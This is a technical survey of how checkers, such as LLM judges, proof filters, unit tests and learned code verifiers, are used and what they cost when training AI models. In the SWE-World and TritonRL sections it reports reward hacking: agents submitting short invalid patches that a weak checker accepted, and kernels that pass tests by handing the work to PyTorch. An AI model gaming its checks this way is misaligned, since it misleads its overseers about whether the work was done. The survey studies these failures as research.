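The 64 checks are not independent, because the same model reads the same text each time. If they were, and a flawed proof had an even chance of passing each one, it would pass all 64 about once in 2 × 10^19 tries. But if 5% of flawed proofs contain only mistakes that the model never notices, at least 5% of flawed proofs will pass however many times it checks. Passing all 64 checks is therefore good evidence only against mistakes the model can notice.

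Using different models as judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined the verdicts of eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. On average, the judges accepted a wrong answer about half the time. With independent errors, at least six of the eight would accept the same wrong answer about 15% of the time, but this happened with a third of the wrong answers.

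Majority voting compounds the errors that judges share. If each judge has a 70% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, that answer will win a majority of nine votes 90% of the time. On MATH-500, moving from one vote to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right ones, so the gap between the two rates (Youden's J) barely changed. Nine votes helped on GPQA, however, a set of graduate-level science questions where the acceptance rate for wrong answers fell by a quarter. Iyengar shows that extra votes make accepted answers less reliable exactly when they raise the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones.

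Requiring every check to pass, as DeepSeek's search does, is stricter than taking a majority but rejects more valid proofs. If each check has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid proof, and these errors are independent, the proof passes all 64 checks only 27% of the time. This works for a search, which can produce another proof, but not for a filter that receives each proof only once. On a set of Putnam solutions, Nie and colleagues found that rejecting any proof with even one bad verdict out of 16 discarded more than 10% of the valid ones.

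Research papers provide more direct evidence of shared blind spots. Nie and colleagues' method found errors that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked in all 11 OpenAI preprints they examined. Experts confirmed the errors, and the papers' main conclusions held after revision. The method also found a mistake in a draft proof of a number-theory conjecture that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers had missed the mistake, as had other AI models in 12 rounds of review.

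### Filtering proofs for an expert

That method, OSVerify, is meant to save experts' time when nearly all the candidates are wrong. Nie and colleagues aim to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the false negative rate under a fixed limit, such as 5%. If a share p of candidates is valid, the checker's false positive rate is f and its false negative rate is m, an expert has to read

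1 + (1 − p) f / [p (1 − m)]

candidates for each valid one that gets through. With one valid candidate in 100 and no filter, that is 100.

OSVerify separates finding faults from confirming them. One model call splits the solution in two, and further calls split the halves again, which gives up to seven overlapping parts including the whole. The model searches each part for faults with the full solution in view. A validator then judges each proposed fault 16 times, classifying it each time as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the largest share of "serious" votes that any one fault receives, which is sensible because one serious fault is enough to invalidate a proof. The system rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

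Nie and colleagues also used GRPO to train the validator on 1,687 proposed faults. They compared both versions with plain voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times. The table shows the share of invalid solutions each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b at a false negative rate of at most 5%.

| Test set | Plain voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
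| Putnam100 (undergraduate competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

If one candidate in 100 were valid, then at the Putnam100 rates an expert would have to read about 65 candidates for each valid one after plain voting, 32 after OSVerify and 12 with the trained validator.

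These rates are somewhat optimistic, because the team chose each threshold on the same solutions it was testing. When they chose the threshold on 100 other valid Putnam proofs instead, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Plain voting rejected no solutions at all, because any threshold that rejected some would have rejected too many valid proofs. The test sets are also small. FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid solutions, so a 5% limit allows only one to be wrongly rejected.

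On Hard2Verify, OSVerify used an average of 187,000 tokens per solution. It used 51,700 of them (more than a quarter) to decide where to split the text, 43,700 to search for faults and an estimated 91,600 to validate those faults. If a model of the same size used 20,000 tokens to write the solution, ρ would be about 9.

Voting with the same number of tokens would have rejected fewer invalid solutions. On Putnam100, increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 lowered the share of invalid solutions rejected from 41.4% to 39.7%. With about 128,000 tokens per solution, voting rejected 41.4%, OSVerify 86.2%, and the version with the trained validator 94.8%.

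### More answers or more checks

When a problem has a short final answer, a developer can avoid checking altogether by sampling many solutions and taking the most common answer. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this kind of majority vote with generative verification at equal cost. If a model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

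C = S (1 + λV)

Here ρ, the ratio of checking compute to solving compute, equals λV, where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution and V is the number of checks per solution. The trained verifier's checks were twice as long as the solutions, so 32 checks per solution made ρ equal to 64. The compute used to produce and check one solution could instead produce 65 solutions for a majority vote.

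Earlier studies counted only the solutions generated, not the checks, which made verification look efficient. With 32 checks per solution, verification matched the accuracy of majority voting using a quarter as many solutions. Once Singhi and colleagues counted the checks, majority voting did better at most practical compute budgets, and verification overtook it only after voting had stopped improving.

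| Model and test | Compute to match the vote | Compute for the larger gain | Gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly double |

MATH consists of high-school competition problems, and AIME is a harder contest. Verification helped most on hard problems, where the right answer may turn up too rarely to win a vote. Better verifiers also moved the crossover. On MATH, a specially trained verifier needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute to reach the same accuracy as one without that training.

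Singhi and colleagues found that once the compute budget C was large enough to make verification worthwhile, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution grew as C^0.39. If the budget increased a hundredfold, the best number of solutions would therefore rise about 14 times and the best number of checks per solution about 6 times.

Iyengar tested an adaptation of this rule on other data. It came within 0.1 percentage points of the best split on MATH-500 but fell 1.2 points short on GPQA, where extra checks helped more. On MATH it fell 12 points short, mainly because it chose a model whose answers exceeded the smallest budgets. This flaw in the adaptation doesn't count against the original finding. Iyengar proposes instead measuring error rates on a small set of labelled tasks and using them to plan the split. This method came within 0.8 points of the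 best split in every setting, but it requires labelling the tasks first. Most of the models in that comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so the method is likely to remain useful longer than the specific numbers.

Other work from 2026 also finds that checking is often a worse use of resources than the alternatives. In the mathematics tests in *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), letting the model reason longer at the start used compute more efficiently than making a second call to check the result. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports that, for questions about videos, checking was worthwhile only if the majority vote left room for improvement and the checker was both clearly stronger than the answering model and from a different model family. Even then, having the checker answer the question itself was sometimes cheaper and more accurate.

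None of this helps much with proofs. Two correct proofs of the same theorem can have almost nothing in common, so a developer can't pick out the most common answer. The developer can give the model longer to think, but still needs a checker to choose between the finished proofs.

### Sampling until something passes

With a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, as Lean is meant to be for formal proofs, a developer can keep sampling until an answer passes or the budget runs out. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that any other checker puts a ceiling on the accuracy, even if sampling is free. If a share p of the attempts at a task is right, and the checker accepts a share t of right answers and f of wrong ones, the ceiling is

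pt / [pt + (1 − p) f]

Sampling more answers doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose 10% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then half of the accepted answers are wrong. If we take the first answer the checker accepts, we get a right one 43% of the time with up to ten attempts, and no more than 50% of the time with up to a thousand.

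Stroebl and colleagues checked programs written for short programming tasks with the original tests, and used a much larger set of tests to establish which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Several of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they generated.

Iyengar found an apparently opposite pattern among 17 models on the same tasks. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weakest model and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two findings are consistent because strong models write far fewer wrong programs. At these rates, if the tests also accept every correct program, about 12% of the accepted programs are wrong for a weak model that is right 10% of the time. For a strong model that is right 90% of the time, only about 3% are wrong, even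 though the tests accept a much larger share of its wrong programs.

Extra attempts can also do harm. Easy tasks get a passing program within a few tries, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for accepting a wrong program at four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. For some models and penalties, it was zero.

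The ceiling is especially low for research problems, where valid solutions are rare. OSVerify with its trained validator rejected 62.3% of invalid solutions on FirstProof-Eval. If one attempt in 100 at a problem were valid, about 2.5% of the solutions it accepted would be valid, even with unlimited sampling, and an expert would have to read about 40 of them to find a valid one.

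## What does it cost to test code, and can a model stand in for the tests?

Unit tests can check code without an expert or a language model, and running them is usually cheap. Preparing the software environment they run in can cost far more, and most developers who replace tests with a model hope to avoid that expense.

### Running tests and building environments

Short, self-contained programs take little compute to test, and the tests take little work to set up. *Ring-lite*'s sandbox tests all the responses in a training step in about a second, so even if all 256 GPUs in the run waited for it, the check would add only 0.03 GPU-seconds per response. Setup was mostly a matter of cleaning existing data. The developers took problems from collections of programming contests, deleted faulty tests, and kept about 14,000 problems for which at least one known solution passed every remaining test.

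Repairs to real software are harder to check. An agent gets a bug report and a copy of the project, and submits a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) collected 16,550 such tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub. The correct patch changes 19 lines on average, and a submission has to pass about 44 tests. Two of these failed before the repair, and the other 42 check that the repair hasn't broken anything else.

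The tests work only if the computer has the right versions of the programming language and every library the project uses. Developers usually arrange this with Docker, a tool that packs software and its libraries into an image that any machine can use to start an isolated copy. Someone has to build an image for each project, find the relevant tests, and write scripts that run them and read the results. According to *Dockerless*, even advanced automatic tools can do this for only a limited share of projects, and many private or old projects have no adequate tests at all. Sun and colleagues' collection has no working environments and covers 3,763 projects. They compare it with three collections that do have them, which cover 1,429, 11 and 10 projects.

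Neither paper reports the money or hours needed to set up an environment. Suppose an engineer paid $50 an hour spends one hour on each, and training uses each task once, with eight rollouts. Setup then costs $6.25 per check. Running the tests for three minutes on one CPU core costs about 0.2 cents at the prices used earlier. A rollout of 2,308 seconds, the average in *Dockerless*, costs $1.28 if it uses a whole GPU. So ρ is about 0.002 for running the tests alone and about 5 with setup included. Both figures would be higher if several rollouts shared the GPU. Using each task ten times would lower the second figure to about 0.5.

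Counting all of the setup as part of checking overstates ρ, because the agent also uses the environment to run code while it works. When *Dockerless* took the environments away from four leading models, the share of tasks they solved fell by 3.0 to 13.9 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) calls test execution an important efficiency bottleneck in training coding agents. The timings in *Dockerless* don't support this for elapsed time. Rollouts there lasted over half an hour, and no checker, including the tests, added more than 180 seconds. But tests can also be a bottleneck because of the computing resources they need. Sun and colleagues point out that starting and managing large numbers of containers, the running copies of Docker images, takes a lot of memory, processor time and storage, and often makes training unstable. Elapsed time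 also matters more for programs that run for hours, such as those that train other models.

### A checker that reads the code instead of running it

The Dockerless checker is a 9-billion-parameter model that judges a patch without running any code. It works in three stages:

1. It reads the bug report and a reference patch, which is a known correct fix, and writes two to four questions. A question might ask where the fix should take effect or what else it could break.
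2. For each question, a separate copy of the model searches the project's files with read-only commands and writes a short answer with evidence.
3. The model reads the answers and both patches, and gives a verdict of 0 or 1. The probability it assigns to 1 becomes the score.

In one example, an agent correctly fixed a bug in matplotlib, a charting library, but wrote the fix differently from the reference patch. A text-similarity measure scored the agent's patch 0.47. The DeepSWE verifier, an earlier learned checker that doesn't search the project, scored it 0.035. The Dockerless checker found that the fix reached both axes of the chart and scored it 0.996.

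The Dockerless checker saves setup, but its reading takes time. It needed about 180 seconds per rollout, including two independent passes whose scores it averaged. It was slower than both the tests and the DeepSWE verifier, and it used GPUs, while the tests mostly need CPUs.

Its developers compared the three kinds of reward by training the same 9-billion-parameter agent with GRPO for 50 steps. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on three benchmarks of real bug reports: SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks from Python projects), SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro.

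| Reward | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| Test results | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |
| Dockerless checker | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| DeepSWE verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |

The Dockerless checker did nearly as well as the tests, but the tests themselves added little. On Verified, the tests raised the score by 1.8 points and the Dockerless checker by 1.4, a difference of two tasks out of 500. On Pro, neither made a clear difference. The DeepSWE verifier didn't improve any of the scores. The agent trained on test results could also run code in a full environment during its rollouts, while the other two worked without one, so its small lead may not come from the reward.

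The checker had a clearer effect at an earlier stage, when the agent learned by imitating finished rollouts. The team selected the 4,000 highest-scoring rollouts from 16,000 made without environments. Imitating those gave 47.7% on Multilingual, compared with 44.3% for a random 4,000 and 41.3% for all 16,000. A set of 4,000 rollouts made with environments did about as well, at 48.3%. Its advantage was concentrated in Rust (7.0 points) and C (13.3 points). The team suspects that the agents in those rollouts learned from compiler errors, which they could see only in a full environment, but doesn't treat results from two languages as proof.

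The Dockerless checker still requires some setup. To train it, the team had a larger model investigate patches for 3,700 bug reports and kept only the investigations whose verdict matched the result of running the tests. Running those tests required someone to build working environments first. The checker saves this work when it judges patches for other projects.

The checker also needs the reference patch every time. For bugs that a project fixed years ago, the patch is already in the project's history, but no reference exists for a bug that nobody has fixed. The checker can therefore help to train an agent on old bugs, but can't judge the agent's work on new ones.

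### Two checkers with the same record

A checker that returns a score can be good at one job and bad at another. One job is separating right patches from wrong ones, and the area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well the scores do this. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right patch scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two right patches score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right patch scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

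On patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Dockerless checker had an AUC of 0.81, against 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.67 for the DeepSWE verifier. Its AUC was 0.78 when it read only the bug report, the candidate patch and the reference patch, without searching the project. Searching therefore accounts for about half of its lead over GPT-5.4, which also saw the reference patch, but for much less of its lead over the DeepSWE verifier. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) lists only the agent's rollout and patch as the DeepSWE verifier's inputs, so the lack of a reference patch may explain part of that verifier's lower score.

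A checker is well calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that 70% of the patches it scores at 0.7 are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups the patches into bands by score. It is the average gap between each band's average score and the share of its patches that are right, with each band weighted by its size. Suppose 60 of 100 patches score 0.9 and 36 of them are right, while the other 40 score 0.2 and 8 of them are right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. Halving every score would change the calibration error but not the AUC.

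Shum and colleagues trained two checkers on 20,000 rollouts each, with different mixtures of data. The checkers performed about equally well at picking the best of several patches for each task, raising the share of tasks solved by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But when they supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, the agent trained with one checker improved steadily, while training with the other collapsed. The checker used in the collapsed run had an AUC 0.095 lower than the other checker's and about three times the calibration error.

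Selecting a patch depends only on which one scores highest, while training uses every score in the group. The table shows how a checker can work for one and fail for the other.

| Patch | Score | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | +1.4 |
| Right | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The checker gives its highest score to a correct patch, so it works well for choosing a single patch. But its AUC is only 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the update penalizes the other correct patch most.

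Shum and colleagues blame the collapse on both poor ranking and poor calibration, but their argument about calibration is weaker. GRPO and the variant they used both standardise rewards within each group. This cancels any shift or stretch applied to all the scores, so a uniformly overconfident checker produces the same updates as a calibrated one. Calibration errors that vary between kinds of patch can still do harm, but they tend to worsen the ranking too. The checker that caused the collapse was worse at both ranking and calibration, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

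### Adding a score to the test result

Shum and colleagues then built a better checker, SWE-RM, which reads the whole rollout and the final patch and outputs yes or no. It needs no reference patch, so it can also judge attempts at unsolved bugs. Using SWE-RM to pick the best of 32 attempts raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that one model solved from 51.6% to 62.0%, and a stronger model's share from 67.0% to 74.6%.

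In reinforcement learning, an agent trained with SWE-RM solved 54.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone. SWE-RM did not replace the tests in this comparison. The better agent's reward combined the test result with SWE-RM's score s, which lies between 0 and 1:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The patch passes the tests | 1 + s |
| The patch fails the tests | s |
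| The agent doesn't finish | s − 0.5 |

Under this rule, a patch that fails never gets a higher reward than one that passes. The learned checker's score, s, matters most when every patch in a group gets the same test result. If they all fail, for example, the tests alone provide no learning signal, but the combined reward still ranks the patches by s, so the agent learns entirely from the checker. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies tiny differences, so two failed patches with scores of 0.10 and 0.12 get advantages of −1 and +1.

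With SWE-RM's score as the only reward, the agent improved faster at first but levelled off lower than with the score and tests combined. On four other benchmarks, the score alone and the tests alone performed within 1.3 points of each other, and the combination beat both by 1.2 to 2.7 points. With a poorly calibrated checker, trained on only 5,000 rollouts, the agent scored half to two-thirds as high as with tests alone. Sun and colleagues point out that the runs without test rewards still needed Docker, because the agent ran code during its rollouts.

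### Simulating the environment as well

Sun and colleagues set out to remove Docker from training altogether. In their system, the agent reads and edits real files, which takes almost no computing power. When the agent tries to run a program, a language model predicts what the program would print. When the agent submits a patch, another model writes a simulated test report and decides whether all the tests would pass.

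The predictions are useful but often wrong. An existing agent solved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with real program output, 60.2% when a 72-billion-parameter model simulated the output, and 55.2% when a 32-billion-parameter model did. These losses of 8.2 and 13.2 points are larger than the average loss of 7.1 points that *Dockerless* reports for agents given no project environment. The agents and benchmarks differ, so the losses aren't directly comparable, but they raise the question of whether simulated output is better than none.

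The 32-billion-parameter model that predicts test results accepted 77% of the patches that passed real tests. Its reported error figures imply that it also accepted about 27% of those that failed, for a Youden's J of about 0.5. It has to reason at length before answering to reach even that accuracy. When each version was trained on 4,000 examples, accuracy was 71.2% with written reasoning and 57.8% without. A version without reasoning takes less computation, but when the team used one as the reward, the agent began reward hacking after about 20 steps, submitting short, invalid patches that the checker accepted.

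With the better checker, the agent's score rose from 52.0% to 55.0% during reinforcement learning. The paper has no matching run with real tests, so it doesn't show how much of the possible gain the simulation captured. The imitation stage provides better evidence, where 5,700 simulated rollouts gave 52.2% and the same number of real ones gave 51.4%.

The system also raised its score to 68.2% by making eight attempts at each task and having the checker choose one. The checker could read the reference patch and the tests when choosing. Someone with an unsolved bug would have neither, so the result doesn't apply to new work.

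Like the Dockerless checker, both models from Sun and colleagues were trained on real Docker runs. The models run on GPUs, whereas containers mostly need CPUs and storage, and the paper doesn't compare the costs.

### What a learned code checker costs to train

SWE-RM took about 20 hours to train on four machines. If each had eight GPUs, that is 640 GPU-hours, or $1,280 at $2 each. The data cost more. The team collected over 400,000 rollouts, ran the tests to label them, and kept about 100,000. At 2,308 seconds each, the rollouts would take about 256,000 hours of agent time. Even if 20 agents shared a GPU, that would be 12,800 GPU-hours, or 20 times the cost of the training. Using less data would have saved money, but a checker trained on 500 examples had about seven times the calibration error of one trained on 100,000.

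In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) measured the computing time needed to train checkers for short contest programs. Each checker receives two to five programs and must identify the only one that passes all the tests. Since the training data already contain the answer, comparing the checker's choice with it gives the reward in under a millisecond. They estimate that using a learned checker to reward a model that writes code takes about 300 milliseconds per program.

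The dollar amounts in the table are based on a price of $10.60 per GPU-hour, about five times the price used elsewhere in this cost comparison, so the ratios are more useful. The accuracy is an average over four test sets, on which random guessing would score about 32%.

| Checker | Longest answer in training | Cost per training step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | $1.21 | 37.8% |
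| 1.5 billion parameters | 16,384 tokens | $7.81 | 44.4% |
| 14 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | $8.56 | 62.7% |
| 14 billion parameters | 16,384 tokens | $36.99 | 80.5% |

The larger model with short answers did far better than the smaller one with long answers, at about the same cost. Training the larger model on a fixed set of good and bad verdicts was cheaper, at $7.09 per step including the cost of preparing the set, and reached 73.9%.

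Even the best checker was less accurate when the wrong programs were nearly right. It found the right program 88.0% of the time when the wrong ones passed at most half of the tests, but only 66.8% of the time when they passed between 70% and 90%. A code writer is likely to produce more of these nearly right programs as it improves. Venkatkrishna and colleagues didn't use their checkers to train a code writer, because repeating the comparison that way would have cost too much.

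There is little reason to use a learned checker for contest programs that already have tests. *Ring-lite*'s sandbox runs the program and also returns a result in under a second. A learned checker is more useful when nobody has written tests, or when the code is hard to install and run.

### Passing the tests and doing the job

All these learned checkers imitate test results, so even a perfect imitation would repeat the tests' mistakes. The tests are themselves a cheap substitute for paying an experienced programmer to read the code and decide whether it does what the project needs.

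Weak tests also occur outside the short programming tasks that Stroebl and colleagues examined. *CodeMidas* (2026), which trains coding agents on tests that it generates, cites an earlier study, PatchDiff, that documented incorrect patches passing the tests in SWE-bench. In training, weak tests add noise to the rewards and give the model gaps to exploit.

In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write GPU programs, called kernels, in the Triton language. Each task gives the model working code that uses PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and asks for a Triton kernel that does the same calculation. The test runs both on five random inputs and compares the results. A model can pass without writing the requested kernel, by writing one that only copies data and leaving the calculation to PyTorch.

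To catch this, Woo and colleagues added rules to detect calls to PyTorch and had a language model with 235 billion parameters judge whether the kernel does the computation. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which each model produced at least one passing kernel in ten attempts, first under the ordinary test and then with the extra checks.

| Model | Single operations: test only | With extra checks | Combined operations: test only | With extra checks |
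|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no special training | 25 | 23 | 56 | 0 |
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 69 | 79 | 14 |
| TritonRL | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |

AutoTriton, which other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, appeared to solve 94% of the harder tasks but actually solved 1%. Qwen3-8B had no special training, and its score also fell, from 56% to 0%, so training isn't the only cause. But on single operations, AutoTriton's code left the work to PyTorch more often than code from the model it started from, which is what reward hacking would produce. TritonRL did best with the extra checks, but it had been trained on rewards from the same checks, which gives it an advantage in this comparison. The extra checks also take more compute, because the kernels have to be read by a judge model with about 30 times as many parameters as the model being trained.

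Other tests are too strict. A bug report might say that the program should show an error message when the user enters a negative number, but the test passes only if the message matches the original programmer's exact wording. An agent that words the message differently fails, even though its patch is correct. Shum and colleagues report that tests from real projects are often too specific, and that some have nothing to do with the bug. Before training SWE-RM, they dropped every task that no agent had solved, because unfair tests were a common reason for those failures. This also removes tasks that are fair but very hard.

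SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind many of the scores in this section, has the same problem. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had lost its value as a measure, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A half-point lead on the benchmark may therefore reflect how well an agent guesses what the tests expect.

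Even accurate tests leave out much of what matters to a project's maintainers. A patch can pass every test but duplicate existing code or make the next change harder. In October 2026, Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched *FrontierCode 2.0*, a benchmark that grades changes by whether a project's maintainer would accept them into the project. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison.

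Maintainers could not apply that standard by hand during training, because a single step can produce more than a thousand patches.

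## What can be trained when every check is an experiment?

An idea for training a language model better can fit into one sentence, such as "average the model's parameters over its recent updates". Testing the idea requires writing the code, training a model with it and measuring the result, which can take thousands of times as much computation as writing the sentence. Protein design has the same problem, except that the test is a laboratory experiment instead of a training run.

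### Training runs as rewards

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns such ideas into scores. One model call proposes an idea in ordinary language. Further calls draft ten versions of the code change, and the system runs the first version that fits into the existing program. The researchers tried this on two problems:

- Post-training. The idea has to improve on GRPO for teaching mathematics to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each idea runs on one GPU, and its score is the trained model's accuracy on a set of validation problems.
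- Pretraining. The idea has to speed up the training of a 124-million-parameter language model. Each idea runs on eight GPUs for 25 minutes, and its score is 1 divided by the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text.

A pretraining check therefore uses 200 GPU-minutes, the highest price in the earlier worked example, where ρ was about 18,600.

Si and colleagues first used the scores to guide a search, without updating the model that generated the ideas. In each round, the model received earlier ideas with their results, then combined the ones that had beaten the baseline or tried to generate something different. Ten rounds produced 500 ideas for post-training and 800 for pretraining.

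| | Baseline | Best from search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after post-training | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pretraining time to a target loss | 35.9 min | 19.7 min | 2.1 min |

The human post-training result came from a student in a Stanford graduate course that set the same problem as an assignment. The pretraining record came from a public leaderboard, and the search fell far short of it. The 69.4% is probably slightly too high, because the winning idea was selected and scored on the same validation problems. Of the three models that ran the search, all from 2025, only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas as the rounds went on.

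At $2 per GPU-hour, testing 800 pretraining ideas costs at most about $5,300, which a research group can easily afford.

### Why the average idea improved and the best one did not

Reinforcement learning needed many more experiments. Si and colleagues used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter model to propose ideas, in groups of 256 ideas for post-training and 128 for pretraining. Running a whole pretraining group at once takes 1,024 GPUs. After 68 updates, the pretraining run had used at most 29,000 GPU-hours, worth $58,000, about 11 times as much as the search.

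The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 in pretraining, and from 0.253 to 0.343 in post-training. The best reward in each group went up and down without a trend. In the pretraining run, versions of two ideas made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a group at the start and 119 by the end. One was averaging the model's parameters over time, and the other was swapping one standard way of rescaling its internal signals for another.

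The scoring explains much of this. An idea whose code failed got a reward of 0, and the baseline's loss of 3.255 corresponds to a reward of 0.307. The best idea from the search reached a loss of 3.141, or a reward of 0.318. Compared with the baseline, a failure therefore lost about 27 times as much reward as the best idea gained. If 63% of a group's ideas run and match the baseline, and the rest fail, the group's average reward is roughly the average at the start of training.

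| Idea | Reward | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0 | −1.30 |
| Matches the baseline | 0.307 | +0.77 |
| Matches the best idea from the search | 0.318 | +0.84 |

GRPO reinforces the outstanding idea only slightly more than one that changes nothing. If the outstanding idea is complicated and its code fails half the time, its average advantage is −0.23, so training discourages it. Si and colleagues found that ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, and that the model's reasoning became much shorter during training.

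Fewer failures could also account for the whole rise in the average. Even after training, the average reward was 0.343, below the unmodified baseline's 0.480.

A developer could reduce this effect by scoring ideas only on how far they beat the baseline. Si and colleagues briefly tried other remedies, including penalizing similar ideas and showing the model its earlier attempts, but stopped those runs after seeing no clear early gains. A researcher needs only one very good idea, whereas GRPO normally optimizes the average score. A search that keeps its best finds therefore suits the task better, and it also needed fewer resources here.

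### Smaller experiments

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead made each experiment faster in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. Their agents work on tasks like those in MLE-bench, a benchmark of past competitions from the website Kaggle, where people compete to write the most accurate prediction programs. An agent writes a program that trains a model on the competition's data, runs it, reads the result and tries again, up to 20 times per rollout. On the original tasks, each run took 196 seconds on average, mostly because the data sets were large, averaging about 4 million examples.

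Zhou and colleagues had language models write new tasks, called SandMLE, from 60 existing ones. Deleting most of the data from the existing tasks instead would have made the scoring invalid, because the medal thresholds come from people who competed on the full data and a fixed test set. One original task was to identify animals in photographs, and its replacement is to identify the type of road damage in 147 artificial images, blurred as if taken from a moving car. The model that writes a task also writes a hidden rule that determines the correct labels, then runs several simple methods on the data to set the score needed for each medal.

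With 50 to 200 examples per task, the average run took 14.3 seconds. A training step used four rollouts on each of 16 tasks. If every rollout ran code 20 times, the step would take about 70 GPU-hours on the original tasks and 5 on the new ones.

After the agents trained on 848 artificial tasks, Zhou and colleagues tested them on 22 real competitions. The table shows in how many of the 22 the agents earned a medal. For comparison, other agents learned only by imitating 60 solutions from a stronger model.

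| Model | Before training | Imitation | SandMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 14 billion parameters | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 30 billion parameters | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The paper presents these results as gains of 20% to 67% over imitation, but each is a difference of one or two competitions. With a different program for organising the agent's attempts, the 30-billion-parameter model won three medals both before and after SandMLE training. On a separate set of 62 competitions, its average standing against human entrants rose from 29.1 to 38.6 out of 100 with one such program and from 26.0 to 28.7 with another. Together, the results suggest that practice on tiny data sets helps with real ones, though perhaps not much.

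An agent trained on tiny data sets can also learn to prefer the wrong method. Suppose a simple method has an error rate of 0.10 + 1/√n after training on n examples, and a large neural network has an error rate of 0.02 + 3/√n. With 100 examples, the simple method makes errors 20% of the time and the network 32%. With 4 million, the figures are about 10% and 2%. An agent that only sees the small data set will learn to avoid the network. It also gets no practice at loading data too large for memory, or at deciding when to abandon a long run.

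Small test sets make the reward noisy too. If a program is right 70% of the time, its measured accuracy on 50 test examples will typically be off by about 6 points, which could easily decide between a silver and a gold medal.

Zhou and colleagues allowed each run 90 seconds in training but four hours in the final tests, and they excluded rollouts that exceeded the training limit from the update. This neither punishes nor rewards slow methods. They didn't separate their results by data set size, so we don't know whether the agents did worse where scale matters. Si and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, since they didn't test any of their winning ideas on a larger model.

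### Programs that finish quickly

A developer can keep the full experiments and use asynchronous training, which updates the model as results arrive instead of waiting for the slowest experiment to finish. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) found that this pushed their agent towards programs that finish quickly. On one text-classification task, it settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical method that ran in under a second, although slower programs scored higher.

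Their explanation is that fast programs produce more results per hour. If the agent chooses program x with probability π(x), and x takes Δt(x) seconds, then in T seconds of training the number of results from x is about

n(x) = π(x) × T / Δt(x)

A one-second program therefore contributes ten times as many updates as a ten-second program that the agent chooses equally often. Yang and colleagues cancel this imbalance by multiplying each update by the program's running time divided by the batch's average running time.

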